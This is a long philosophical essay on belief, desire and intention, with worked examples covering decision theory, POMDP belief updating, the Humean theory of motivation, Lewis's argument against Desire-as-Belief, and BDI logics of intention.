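On a realist reading, credences and utilities measure states of the agent that help cause its choices. The alternative, as-if attribution, treats them as only summarising a pattern in the agent's preferences. Ramsey moved away from a psychological reading in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

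The theorems alone do not support realism. They show that a probability and a utility function would reproduce the agent's preferences, but something quite different could have produced those preferences. One program might store a credence in rain and the four values from the umbrella table, and compare 7.4 with 7.0. Another might contain only the rule "take the umbrella if the forecast chance of rain is above 25%". If the first program takes its credence from the same forecast, the two will make the same umbrella choices, but only the first has separate parts for belief and desire that a programmer could change. If the programmer wanted getting wet to count as worse, changing a stored value in the first program would shift its threshold, while the second would need a new rule.

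As-if attribution has problems too, at least as an account of what belief is. Savage defined "more likely" in terms of preferences between bets. By this definition, someone indifferent to every outcome could not find rain more likely than snow, though it seems obvious that such a person could. People with Allais's preferences also have beliefs and desires, although no expected-utility function fits their preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that representation theorems can neither explain what credences and utilities are nor justify the norms that govern them. A realist can accept this and look for other evidence, such as what people find surprising or judge more likely. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* contrasts such "epistemic" approaches, which measure beliefs by their relations to one another, with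 approaches that measure them through choice.

### What utility blurs

In Jeffrey's theory, taking the umbrella and staying dry have desirabilities in the same sense, so one cannot tell from a desirability value whether the woman wants something for its own sake or only as a means. Savage's theory separates the two by assigning utilities to outcomes and only expected utilities to acts, but the theorist must decide in advance which things count as outcomes.

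A single scale also represents a desire that takes priority over others as just a very strong desire. Suppose someone will not kill an innocent person whatever the benefit. If killing has a utility of −1,000, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. A *lexical* ranking would instead compare options on killing first and use everything else only to break ties. But nearly every act carries some small chance of killing someone, so the first comparison would settle almost every choice. People also accept small risks of death for small gains. Many would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though they say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth taking for $10.

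The third difficulty is that an agent may be unable to compare some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person need not have a preference between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. This problem arises if preference is a judgment, which a person may lack, but not if it is simply choice, because anyone who has to choose will choose something. Assigning the options equal utilities would misdescribe her, because it implies that she would prefer either one if it were slightly improved, and she may not. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without becoming inconsistent. Joyce assumes complete rankings in his proof but thinks that the full theory should not require them.

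### Acting over time

The umbrella decision is a single choice, whereas a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot see directly. In the standard version, set out by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, the world is in a hidden state at each step, and the agent receives a partly reliable observation. The agent then chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's world-model consists of a *transition rule*, which gives the probability of each new state after each action, and an *observation rule*, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Its belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

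A utility for each step, added up over time, represents the agent's desires. Levine's more general version assigns a utility to the whole course of events. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. The best policy has the highest expected total utility.

The agent updates its belief in two stages. Suppose the woman is now in an office without windows, and at four o'clock her credence that it is raining is 0.2. She will go home at five. According to her world-model, rain has a 0.7 chance of lasting until then, and dry weather has a 0.2 chance of turning to rain. Her predicted credence in rain at five is therefore

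0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

At five a colleague comes in wearing a wet coat. She expects a wet coat with probability 0.8 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is dry. Bayes's rule divides the probability of rain and a wet coat together by the total probability of a wet coat:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77

A dry coat would have reduced her credence to 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.09. With the values in the umbrella table, she takes an umbrella after seeing a wet coat and leaves it behind after seeing a dry one.

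The same numbers give the value of the observation. If she has to decide before the colleague arrives, her best option is to take the umbrella, with an expected utility of 7.4. If she can look at the coat first, her expected utility is 8.3, made up of 2.0 from the cases with a wet coat and 6.3 from those with a dry one. She should therefore wait for the colleague if waiting lowers her utility by less than 0.9. She wants to see the coat only because it will help her choose. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Standard theories treat the agent's values as fixed while it learns, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to agents who refine their values and proves a similar theorem for them.

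In a POMDP, the probability distribution over hidden states serves as belief, the transition rule contains the agent's means-end beliefs, and the utilities serve as desire. The division is clear on the causal reading of direction of fit, because observations change the distribution while the utilities stay the same and guide action. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a friendly goal and a false world-model. Its map labels a highway as the delivery destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer who saw only the landing could attribute it to a different goal.

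Exact planning in a POMDP soon becomes impractical. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps, and the best policy has to allow for all of them. Artificial agents therefore use approximations, and both they and people need a way to avoid reconsidering every option at every step.

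## Can a belief motivate without a desire?

The models in the previous section represent probabilities and utilities separately and need both to choose an action. The Humean theory of motivation similarly holds that belief alone never moves people to act. But people often seem to act on a belief about what they ought to do. David Lewis (1988) imagined a philosopher voting on a new colleague. She would love to work with Neiss and wants nothing to do with Meane, but Meane is slightly better at philosophy. She believes that hiring Meane would be best, so she reluctantly votes for Meane.

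The voter's belief about what is good seems to have overcome her desire to work with Neiss. Lewis, a Humean, replied that she also has a desire to hire the best candidate. He called this desire "cold" because she feels no enthusiasm about satisfying it, and he called her desire to work with Neiss "warm". An opponent can ask why we should believe in the cold desire if the belief alone explains the vote.

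### Smith's argument from goals

Michael Smith gave a general answer in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). It concerns *motivating* reasons, which explain why someone acts, as opposed to *normative* reasons, which count in favour of acting. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a woman standing on a man's foot. She has a normative reason to get off. Her motivating reason for staying there is that she wants to hurt him and believes that this hurts. Smith's argument has three premises:

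1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

Most actions clearly have a goal, but Sabine Döring points to people who kick a table out of anger with no further end in mind. Sinhababu (2018) replies in *Précis of Humean Nature* that anger includes a desire to act violently. Kicking the table is a way of acting violently, so it needs no further end.

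Smith explains "fit" by how a state responds to perception. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and it disposes the person to make p true. David Sobel and David Copp (2001) describe counterexamples. A man may go on believing that it won't snow tonight after hearing a forecast of snow that he considers reliable, so his belief persists as a desire is supposed to. A basketball fan may want her team to win but stop wanting it as soon as they fall behind, so her desire disappears as a belief is supposed to.

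Smith can reply that he described only tendencies, and that stubborn believers and fickle fans are exceptions. The word "perceives" is a harder problem for him. If perceiving that p is false means believing that it is false, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it means only that p seems false, his account gives the wrong result, because people go on believing that a straight stick in water is straight even though it looks bent. A Humean could adopt a different account of fit. Alex Gregory has proposed one based on reasons, and Avery Archer one based on the inferences that an attitude supports.

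Mary Clayton Coleman (2008) objects that no single notion of fit meets all the requirements of Smith's argument. If the world must fit any state that disposes an agent to change the world, then anyone with a goal is in such a state. But that state might be a belief that something is worth doing, and Smith has not shown that it is a desire. If we instead define this kind of fit so narrowly that only desires have it, an opponent can deny that having a goal always involves such a state. Philip Pettit had argued more broadly in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith neither identifies the central issue between the two sides nor settles it in the Humeans' favour.

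### Desires produced by reasoning

Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it may not establish the Humean view. Thomas Nagel accepted in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a desire accompanies every intentional action. But while some desires, such as hunger, come over us, we arrive at others by deliberating. If the voter wants to hire Meane because she has concluded that Meane is the best candidate, a belief produced her desire.

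Smith allows this. On his view, a person can acquire a new desire because she believes that rationality requires it. Sinhababu thinks that this makes the passions the slaves of reason, and accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians". His own version of the theory, which Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, sets out, combines two theses:

- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action:** action requires a desire, and the only other mental state it requires is a means-end belief.
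- **Desire Out? Desire In!:** reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire is among its premises.

According to the thesis about reasoning, the voter can't reason from "hiring Meane would be best" to wanting to hire Meane unless she already has a relevant desire, such as wanting the best candidate to get the job.

Hume may not have gone this far. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin quote his remark that the prospect of pain or pleasure from an object makes us feel aversion or attraction to it. In this case, a belief seems to produce a desire. Sinhababu's thesis can still be true if this response isn't reasoning, or if it depends on an aversion to pain that we already had.

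The stronger theory matters for ethics because many philosophers hold that moral judgments are beliefs that can motivate people by themselves. If they are right and Sinhababu's two theses are also true, human beings cannot make moral judgments. Smith avoids this result by holding that a moral belief can create a desire, while Sinhababu denies that moral beliefs motivate anyone without a desire.

A Humean who can always suppose a hidden desire cannot be proved wrong. For example, some people with depression say that they strongly want to do things but have no motivation to do them, which seems to conflict with Smith's account of desire. A Humean can answer that their motivation is too weak for them to notice, but it is hard to see what these people could report that would count against this answer. Sinhababu tries to make his theory testable by presenting it as an empirical claim about human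 beings and by listing effects of desire other than action. His definition of desire already includes feelings about how likely an outcome is. He adds that a desire directs a person's attention to whatever she associates with what she wants, and that vivid images of what she wants strengthen her feelings and her motivation.

Sinhababu uses these effects to explain the feeling of obligation, which Kant and others attributed to something other than desire. Someone who may have to break a promise feels anxious, keeps thinking about the person they made it to, and is relieved if they find a way to keep it. Sinhababu recognises these as signs of aversion, which he counts as a kind of desire. In a case that Stephen Darwall proposed against the Humean theory, Roberta learns that other people are suffering and forms a desire to help them, apparently from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu takes her shock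 and dismay as evidence that she was already averse to suffering.

The explanation of obligation is persuasive, but Roberta's case is less clear. Her dismay suggests that she is averse to suffering by the time she becomes dismayed. An opponent can say that learning about the suffering created the aversion, which then caused the dismay. Sinhababu can answer that his account is simpler, since his opponent needs an additional way of acquiring desires. He makes no claim about all possible agents, so his theory allows for a machine whose beliefs lead to action without any desire.

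### Besires

Smith's argument also assumes that no state is both a belief and a desire. A *besire* would be a state that represents the world as a belief does and motivates as a desire does. Philosophers have suggested moral beliefs, hope and hunger as examples.

Smith considers the idea of a besire incoherent. When a person perceived that p was false, a besire that p would have to disappear because it was a belief and persist because it was a desire. Danielle Bromwich (2010) replies that the two roles can involve different contents. A woman who believes that adultery is wrong would give up her belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. But the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong.

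Bromwich's reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that besires exist. A Humean can say that the woman has a belief and a separate desire that usually occur together. If she could still believe that adultery is wrong after losing all inclination to be faithful, the Humean description would be better. A defender of besires would have to say that she no longer has quite the same belief, or that the belief motivates her only under favourable conditions.

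### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory argues for a simpler view, that wanting something is just believing that one has a reason to bring it about. He compares desire with disbelief. To disbelieve that it is raining is to believe that it isn't, so we don't need to think of disbelief as a separate attitude. On his view, a desire has both directions of fit, and Bromwich's point about contents explains how this is possible. For example, a woman's desire for tea is correct only if she has a reason to drink some, and it also disposes her to drink some.

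Gregory defines desire in terms of reasons rather than goodness, partly because of David Velleman's example of Satan wanting things he considers evil. Satan presumably doesn't think evil is good, but he may well think he has reasons to pursue it.

In one of his arguments, Gregory agrees with Humeans that only desires motivate, and with many of their critics that beliefs about reasons can motivate. He thinks the simplest explanation of these two claims, which philosophers often treat as opposed, is that those beliefs are desires. He means only a person's beliefs about her own reasons, because someone can believe that a friend has every reason to call his mother without being moved to do anything.

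The book's reviewer in *Mind* doubts that only desires motivate, and gives the example of Kunal, who is exhausted and doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but goes because he thinks he has most reason to help. In *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, Gregory argues that people often deny having desires that they do have. A man who says he doesn't want to go to work may mean only that he doesn't enjoy it, and if pressed, he would agree that he wants to go so that he can pay his rent. The reviewer answers that Kunal doesn't deny wanting to help. Kunal implies that he has a weak desire to help, and says that his belief moved him. Someone who already thinks that only desires motivate will credit Kunal with a stronger desire, but Kunal's account gives other people no reason to do so.

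Gregory's other main argument concerns rationality. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, Vernon has a reason to get one that Jordan lacks, even if they would enjoy it equally. Believing that one has a reason to do something also makes doing it rational, at least somewhat. Gregory can explain this similarity because he thinks the desire and the belief are the same state. A bare disposition to act, like that of Quinn's radio man, could cause an action without making it rational. The reviewer objects that this ties rationality too closely to the strength of desires. If someone strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person, Gregory's view suggests that, other things being equal, buying the latte would be rational.

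Animals are a problem for Gregory because they seem to want things without having beliefs about reasons. He replies that many animals have only states that resemble desires. He thinks it matters that human desires respond to reasoning about means and ends far more than the corresponding states in animals do. His position is consistent, but it means that a thirsty woman and a thirsty rat don't want water in the same sense.

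Appetites such as thirst raise a related difficulty, since they don't look like beliefs. Gregory identifies thirst with a bodily feeling. People usually take this feeling as a reason to drink, and so they want to drink, but someone could have the feeling without taking it as a reason.

Gregory must also explain weakness of will, in which people fail to do what they believe they have most reason to do. He says that beliefs about reasons dispose people to act but don't always motivate them. For example, a soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy yet feel no motivation to do so. Gregory also distinguishes the strength of a desire, which depends on how weighty the person thinks the reason is, from how strongly the desire motivates.

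Desires that conflict with a person's beliefs are a harder case for Gregory. The reviewer imagines a man who, after working in the hot sun, sees a vat of creamy red paint. It reminds him of a strawberry smoothie, and he feels drawn to drink it, although he knows it would taste awful and is sure he has no reason to. If he wants to drink the paint, Gregory's view implies that the man also believes he has a reason to. People do sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, but this man seems no more confused than someone who knows that a stick in water only looks bent. The reviewer is inclined to say that his desire is an appearance of reasons, not a belief.

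Gregory objects that desires can be rational or irrational, while appearances never are. Seeing the stick as bent, for example, is not irrational. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that Gregory makes desires more sensitive to evidence than they are. If desires were beliefs, people would be systematically mistaken to treat the two differently. McCormack thinks that desires come from an emotional capacity to detect value, which depends on how the person already represents things. Evidence can therefore change a desire by changing those representations, but some desires persist despite it because of how the capacity works. McCormack's account fits the case of the man and the paint better than Gregory's does, since the paint still attracts him after he knows what it is.

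### Lewis's argument against Desire-as-Belief

Lewis tried to refute a more precise connection between desire and beliefs about the good. According to *Desire-as-Belief*, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) is the desirability of A, measured here from 0 to 1, and P is the agent's credence. In this simple version, A is either good or not.

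Lewis also assumed *Invariance*, the principle that learning A doesn't change A's desirability. Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* why one might accept this. The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are already conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change them. If the values of the fully specified possibilities also stay the same, so does V(A).

The argument then runs as follows:

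1. Before the agent learns A, Desire-as-Belief gives V(A) = P(A is good).
2. After she learns A, it makes the new desirability of A equal to P(A is good, given A).
3. By Invariance, the new desirability equals the old one.
4. So P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good).

The conclusion requires A and "A is good" to be *independent*, meaning that learning A doesn't change the agent's credence that A is good. They may be independent in her initial credences, but Lewis showed that learning something else can make them dependent.

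Suppose the voter is no longer sure about Meane. Her credence that Meane will get the job is 0.5, her credence that this would be good is 0.4, and the two propositions are independent. A better-informed colleague then tells her only that at least one of them is true. She rules out the case in which both are false and divides the other probabilities by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again.

| | Before | After |
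|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this would be good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Meane gets the job, and this would not be good | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but this would have been good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and this would not have been good | 0.3 | 0 |

Her credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job rises from 0.4 to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.571. Her credence that it would be good *given* that Meane gets the job stays at 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5 before, 0.286 ÷ 0.714 after). The two propositions are no longer independent, so Desire-as-Belief and Invariance cannot both hold for her. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that weakening the thesis to require only that its two sides be nearly equal would not help, because the gap can be large.

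Lewis thought that one had to give up either Desire-as-Belief or Bayesian updating, and he gave up Desire-as-Belief. Williams suspects that the mistake is assuming that an agent can rationally update on any proposition. It isn't obvious that an agent could learn a purely factual proposition without changing any of her views about goodness. This doubt is reasonable, but the voter's conversation with her colleague doesn't seem impossible.

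### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that neither Humeans nor their opponents need Desire-as-Belief. He proposes that a rational person wants something as much as she expects good from it:

V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

In Lewis's thesis, desirability depends on what is likely given A, but the credence that A is good does not. In Broome's, both sides of the equation depend on what is likely given A, so the voter's conversation can't make them unequal.

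Broome's thesis also allows for degrees of goodness. The simple thesis does not, which is a problem for it even without Lewis's proof. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson imagine that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. If our credence that it would be good for Ann to be saved is 0.95, Desire-as-Belief makes the desirability of saving her 0.95 as well. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving only Ann, in the sense that an even chance of saving both or neither would be as good as saving her for certain. Saving both would then have a desirability of about 1.9, but no credence can be higher than 1. Broome's thesis has no such limit, so the world might be good to degree 0 if both drown, 5 if one survives and 10 if both do.

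In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest that an anti-Humean could say that Lewis's proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express anti-Humeanism. They also propose replacing Jeffrey's desirability with the expected utility of causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely they would be if the agent acted.

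Invariance does not hold for causal expected value. Suppose an open box contains $1,000, and a highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he expected the agent to leave the open one behind. Her credence that the million is there is 0.5, and her choice can't change whether it is. Taking both boxes therefore has a causal expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $501,000. If she learns that she will take both, she gains evidence that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. If her credence in the million then falls to 0.01, the causal expected value of taking both falls to $11,000.

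This blocks Lewis's proof as he stated it. But Williams constructs a similar proof for an agent who knows the objective chances, using a common formulation of causal decision theory. One other formulation avoids this proof, though he has separate objections to it. The case of Ann and Bob also remains a problem, because a causal version with only two levels of goodness still can't make saving both twice as desirable as saving one.

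Hájek and Pettit question a different assumption, that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. On the theory that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who says something is good means that she approves of it. If the meaning of "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind, the voter's sentence "it would be good for Meane to get the job" could express a different proposition after her conversation. The probability of the new proposition might match her desire.

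Lewis anticipated this reply and found it too easy. One can usually find a proposition whose probability matches a given level of desire, but that is no reason to think the proposition is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories do relate goodness or rightness to the agent. One such theory holds that the right act for a person is whichever maximises the good as she expects it.

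Such theories make disagreement harder to understand. If the voter says that hiring Meane would be good and a colleague denies it, both may be reporting their own attitudes accurately. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike will take such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. This gives them something to discuss, though their statements still don't contradict each other.

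In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) accepts Invariance but argues that Lewis begs the question by treating A and "A is good" as logically separate. According to Campbell, Desire-as-Belief implies that the probability of "A is good" must equal the probability that something good happens given A. Learning A can't change a probability that is already conditional on A, so independence would always hold and credences like the voter's would be impossible. However, Lewis had an earlier proof that no proposition can match a conditional probability in this systematic way. Campbell considers that proof controversial, but his reply depends on it being wrong.

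### Whether Invariance is true

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance because it conflicts with the usual form of Jeffrey's theory. In that theory, a proposition's desirability moves to a neutral value as the agent becomes certain of it. Jeffrey set this value at zero, the desirability of a tautology such as "it is dry or it is not dry". Ada, from the previous section, values a dry day at 10. If she learns that it is dry, the desirability of dry weather must therefore fall to 0. Bradley and List (2008) point out in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that Desire-as-Belief makes Invariance and independence equivalent. Without Invariance, a defender of the thesis need not accept independence, and Lewis's proof fails.

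This reply depends on the choice of scale. We could instead keep Ada's values at 10 and −15 and let the tautology's desirability rise from 0 to 10 when she learns that it is dry. On either scale, a dry day is worth 25 more to her than a wet one, before and after she learns this. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Invariance fails because of how Jeffrey's theory assigns numbers, and that the agent's ranking of possibilities need not change. Jeffrey was not consistent on this point. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, which also argues against Invariance, he and Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies it. Lewis's proof therefore fails if desirability measures how welcome news would be, but it still works if the values of complete possibilities stay fixed, as Williams assumes.

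Measuring desirability as news also creates a problem for Broome. When Ada learns that it is dry, the desirability of dry weather falls, but the probability of each degree of goodness given dry weather seems to stay the same. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the goodness of dry days change from degree 10 to degree 0 when she learns this. "Good to degree 10" then applies to different possibilities before and after she learns it, much as "good" does for Hájek and Pettit.

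### Was the thesis anti-Humean?

The Ann and Bob case shows that the simple version of Desire-as-Belief fails, whether or not Lewis's proof succeeds. Broome's version survives, but it adds little to Jeffrey's formula once we group possibilities by how good they are.

Lewis considered Desire-as-Belief anti-Humean because it makes certain desires inseparable from certain beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree because the thesis is about rational agents, so it doesn't imply that any belief is a desire or that ordinary people want what they think is good. Smith explicitly allows Humeans to hold that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. This is harder for Sinhababu to accept, because on his theory a person can't reason her way to the required desire unless she already has a suitable one. Ruth Weintraub instead objected that no sensible anti-Humean would accept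 Lewis's formula, and Steven Daskal builds on her objection in *Absolute value as belief* (2010).

According to Broome, Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny this. His equation is true whether goodness determines desire or desire determines goodness, so it can't settle the disagreement. Two different programs could satisfy it. One might store a fixed value for each outcome and define the outcome's goodness as that value. The other might store probabilities about how good each outcome is, revise them when it receives evidence, and calculate desirabilities from them. Evidence could change what the second program pursues for its own sake, but only how the first program pursues what it already values.

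## Why planning agents need intentions as well

Decision theory ranks an agent's options but covers little of what changes once the agent has decided. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that deciding produces an *intention*, a third kind of state that does not reduce to beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that persists, guides further planning and rules out conflicting options. Logicians in artificial intelligence soon formalized his theory. Logics and program designs that represent the three states separately are called belief-desire-intention, or *BDI*.

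### Bratman's argument

On a belief-desire account, a man who raises his arm to signal for a cab acts intentionally just because he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one, so the account needs no separate state of intending. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* starts instead with intentions for the future and asks why people form them rather than waiting to decide until it is time to act. One reason is that deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. The other is that people need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with one another.

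This case adapts one of his. A woman staying in a hotel intends to fly home on Sunday evening, so she needs a way to get to the airport. An airport limousine leaves in the afternoon, but she already plans to meet a friend then, so she rules it out without comparing its merits. She can still take a cab, which is faster, or a bus, which is cheaper. Suppose each has an expected utility of 8. Her beliefs and desires favour neither, and she picks the bus.

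She now looks up the timetable, finds some change and tells her friend when she has to leave. She does nothing to arrange a cab, though she still thinks a cab would be just as good. Her intention to take the bus has ended her deliberation about how to travel, and she now has to work out how to catch the bus. The intention also rules out options that would make her miss it, such as a long dinner with her friend.

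According to Bratman, such plans must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent must work out the means and preliminary steps in time to carry the plans out. Neither requirement applies to desires. The woman can want both the dinner and the bus, but she can't rationally plan on both if she believes they conflict.

Plans would be of little use if she kept reconsidering them. Suppose she learns that the cab is cheaper than she thought, which raises its expected utility to 8.5. If she reconsidered, she would switch and gain 0.5, but she would lose, say, 1 by having to work out new times and call her friend again. She therefore does better to keep her plan. If the cab's expected utility had risen to 10, reconsidering would be worthwhile.

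An agent can't work out every time whether an intention is worth reconsidering, because working that out is itself a kind of deliberation. According to Bratman, people mostly rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and a habit is reasonable if it serves their rational desires well enough in the long run. So it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned on reflection. Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs. Bratman thinks this comparison is misleading because it hides the reasons for keeping an intention when those beliefs change.

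### Intending, believing and expecting

The demand for consistency makes it irrational to intend an action while believing that one won't do it. If the woman learns that the bus isn't running, she has to reconsider. But it isn't irrational to intend an action and merely lack the belief that one will do it. She can intend to catch the bus without believing that she will, for instance because she knows traffic may delay her. Bratman called these two claims together the *asymmetry thesis*.

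An agent can also expect something to result from what she intends without intending it. In the standard example, a woman intends to have a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. The *side-effect problem* is to explain why an agent need not intend everything she expects to result from her action. Bratman's account of what intentions do suggests an explanation. If the woman intended the pain, she would have to find a means to it, and taking a painkiller would conflict with her plans. But she wouldn't look for another way to cause pain if the filling turned out to be painless, and she may take a painkiller because she expects the filling to hurt.

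### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presented the first influential logic of intention. It uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could go, each a single line of events running through past and future. An agent believes p if p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. She selects some of these worlds as her goal worlds, and she has p as a goal if p is true in all of them. A goal in this sense is something she has chosen. The woman at the hotel wants the bus and the cab equally, but she takes the bus in all her goal worlds.

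An intention is a goal with a certain kind of persistence. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the definitions in a slightly simplified form, which runs as follows once the original clause about other reasons is restored:

`AGoal(p) = Goal(◇p) ∧ Bel(¬p)`

`PGoal(p) = AGoal(p) ∧ [AGoal(p) U (Bel(p) ∨ Bel(□¬p) ∨ r)]`

`Intend(p) = PGoal(p) ∧ Bel(◇(she does something that makes p true))`

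Here ◇ means "at some time", □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and U means "until". In the first line, an agent has an *achievement goal* if she has chosen that p will be true and believes it isn't true yet. In the second, she has a *persistent goal* if she keeps that achievement goal until she believes p is true, believes it never will be, or some further condition r holds. In the third, she intends p if she also believes she will do something to bring it about.

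The condition r covers goals whose reason no longer holds. For example, a student comes back late without his key and plans to climb over the dormitory wall. When another student opens the door, the first student drops his plan, although he hasn't climbed the wall and still could.

The dentist case tests these definitions. Leaving r aside, the argument has four steps:

1. The woman believes that fillings always hurt, so every belief world in which she has a filling is one in which she has pain.
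2. Her goal worlds are all belief worlds, and in each of them she has the filling. She therefore has pain in each of them, which makes pain a goal.
3. She believes that she isn't in pain yet, so pain is also an achievement goal.
4. On her way there, she learns that an injection will numb the tooth. She can now choose worlds with a painless filling, and she does. She has dropped the goal of pain without believing that she has had it or that it is impossible, so it wasn't a persistent goal and she didn't intend it.

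The definitions allow her to intend the filling without intending the pain, but only because she later changes her mind about fillings. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that the problem remains if she never changes her mind. Suppose nobody mentions an injection, and she has the filling and feels the pain. Her goal of pain then lasts until she believes she is in pain, so it counts as persistent. She also believed that going to the dentist would hurt, so the definitions imply that she intended the pain. Whether she intended it that morning would depend on whether someone told her that afternoon about an injection, which is hard to accept.

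### Other objections to the definition

Munindar Singh raised three more objections in 1992, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger try to answer in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007). The most serious is that persistence alone seems to guarantee success. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a persistent goal forever. Suppose a man has the persistent goal that it will snow, is always right when he believes it is snowing, and never comes to think snow impossible. He must drop the goal at some point, and he can drop it only when he believes it is snowing. So it will snow, even if he does nothing. Singh, Rao and Georgeff call this a major conceptual weakness in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logics for multi-agent systems, because intending something doesn't imply knowing how to achieve it.

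Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents don't procrastinate forever. Unless an agent comes to believe that its goal is impossible, it will at some point have a plan that it believes will work. This brings action back into the theory, but by assuming that the agent will find a plan, which the man who wants snow may never do.

Singh also pointed out that if intending an action means having the persistent goal of having just done it, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just rung an alarm already believes that she has, so she can't have that goal again. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their outcomes. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is in earshot by then, and a lumberjack's second stroke is meant to deepen the cut.

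His third objection was that an agent with two intentions would have to know in advance how to interleave all the steps. Creel and colleagues answer this by separating a weak intention, a commitment to bring about a result oneself, from a strong one, which adds a complete plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out. The distinction is close to Bratman's view that plans start out partial. They concede that their own version still has some of the side-effect problem.

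Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin changed the definition of an achievement goal. Under the original definition, a general who sends a message and believes he will never find out whether it arrived can still have the goal that it arrives, even though he expects never to be able to drop that goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin rule this case out by requiring that the agent's goal be to *believe* p. As Meyer and colleagues explain, Herzig and Longin also require only that the agent not yet believe p, so she keeps her goal while unsure whether she has achieved it. The second change is an improvement, but the first seems too strict, since someone who buries a letter for people to find in two hundred years can surely intend them to read it.

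The dentist case exposes another fault. The woman intends to have her tooth filled, but the dentist fills it, so no action of hers achieves this. David Sadek and Philippe Bretier proposed that the agent need only choose to do something after which someone else may achieve the goal. They also considered a stronger definition, under which the agent is committed to every means she believes would work. Critics objected that a person who intends to go to Paris during a train strike would then be committed to stealing a car if that were the only way to get there.

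### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, with its own set of worlds. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Several belief worlds together represent the agent's uncertainty about the facts, while the branches within a world represent what the agent could do. They compare this with a decision tree, in which chance determines some forks and the agent chooses at the others. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch from the present, and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

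Goal worlds and intention worlds are formed partly by removing branches. If the woman at the hotel can take a bus or a cab in a belief world, the matching goal world may keep only the branches on which she reaches the airport, and the intention world may keep only those on which she takes the bus. She does not have to believe that she will succeed, because an attempt can fail and her belief worlds still contain other branches.

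Branching-time models help with the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger and is confident of succeeding. He infers that she will be safe, so he drops his intention to save her. In a branching-time model, he can believe that there is a way to save her without believing that she will be safe on every branch, so he has no reason to drop his intention.

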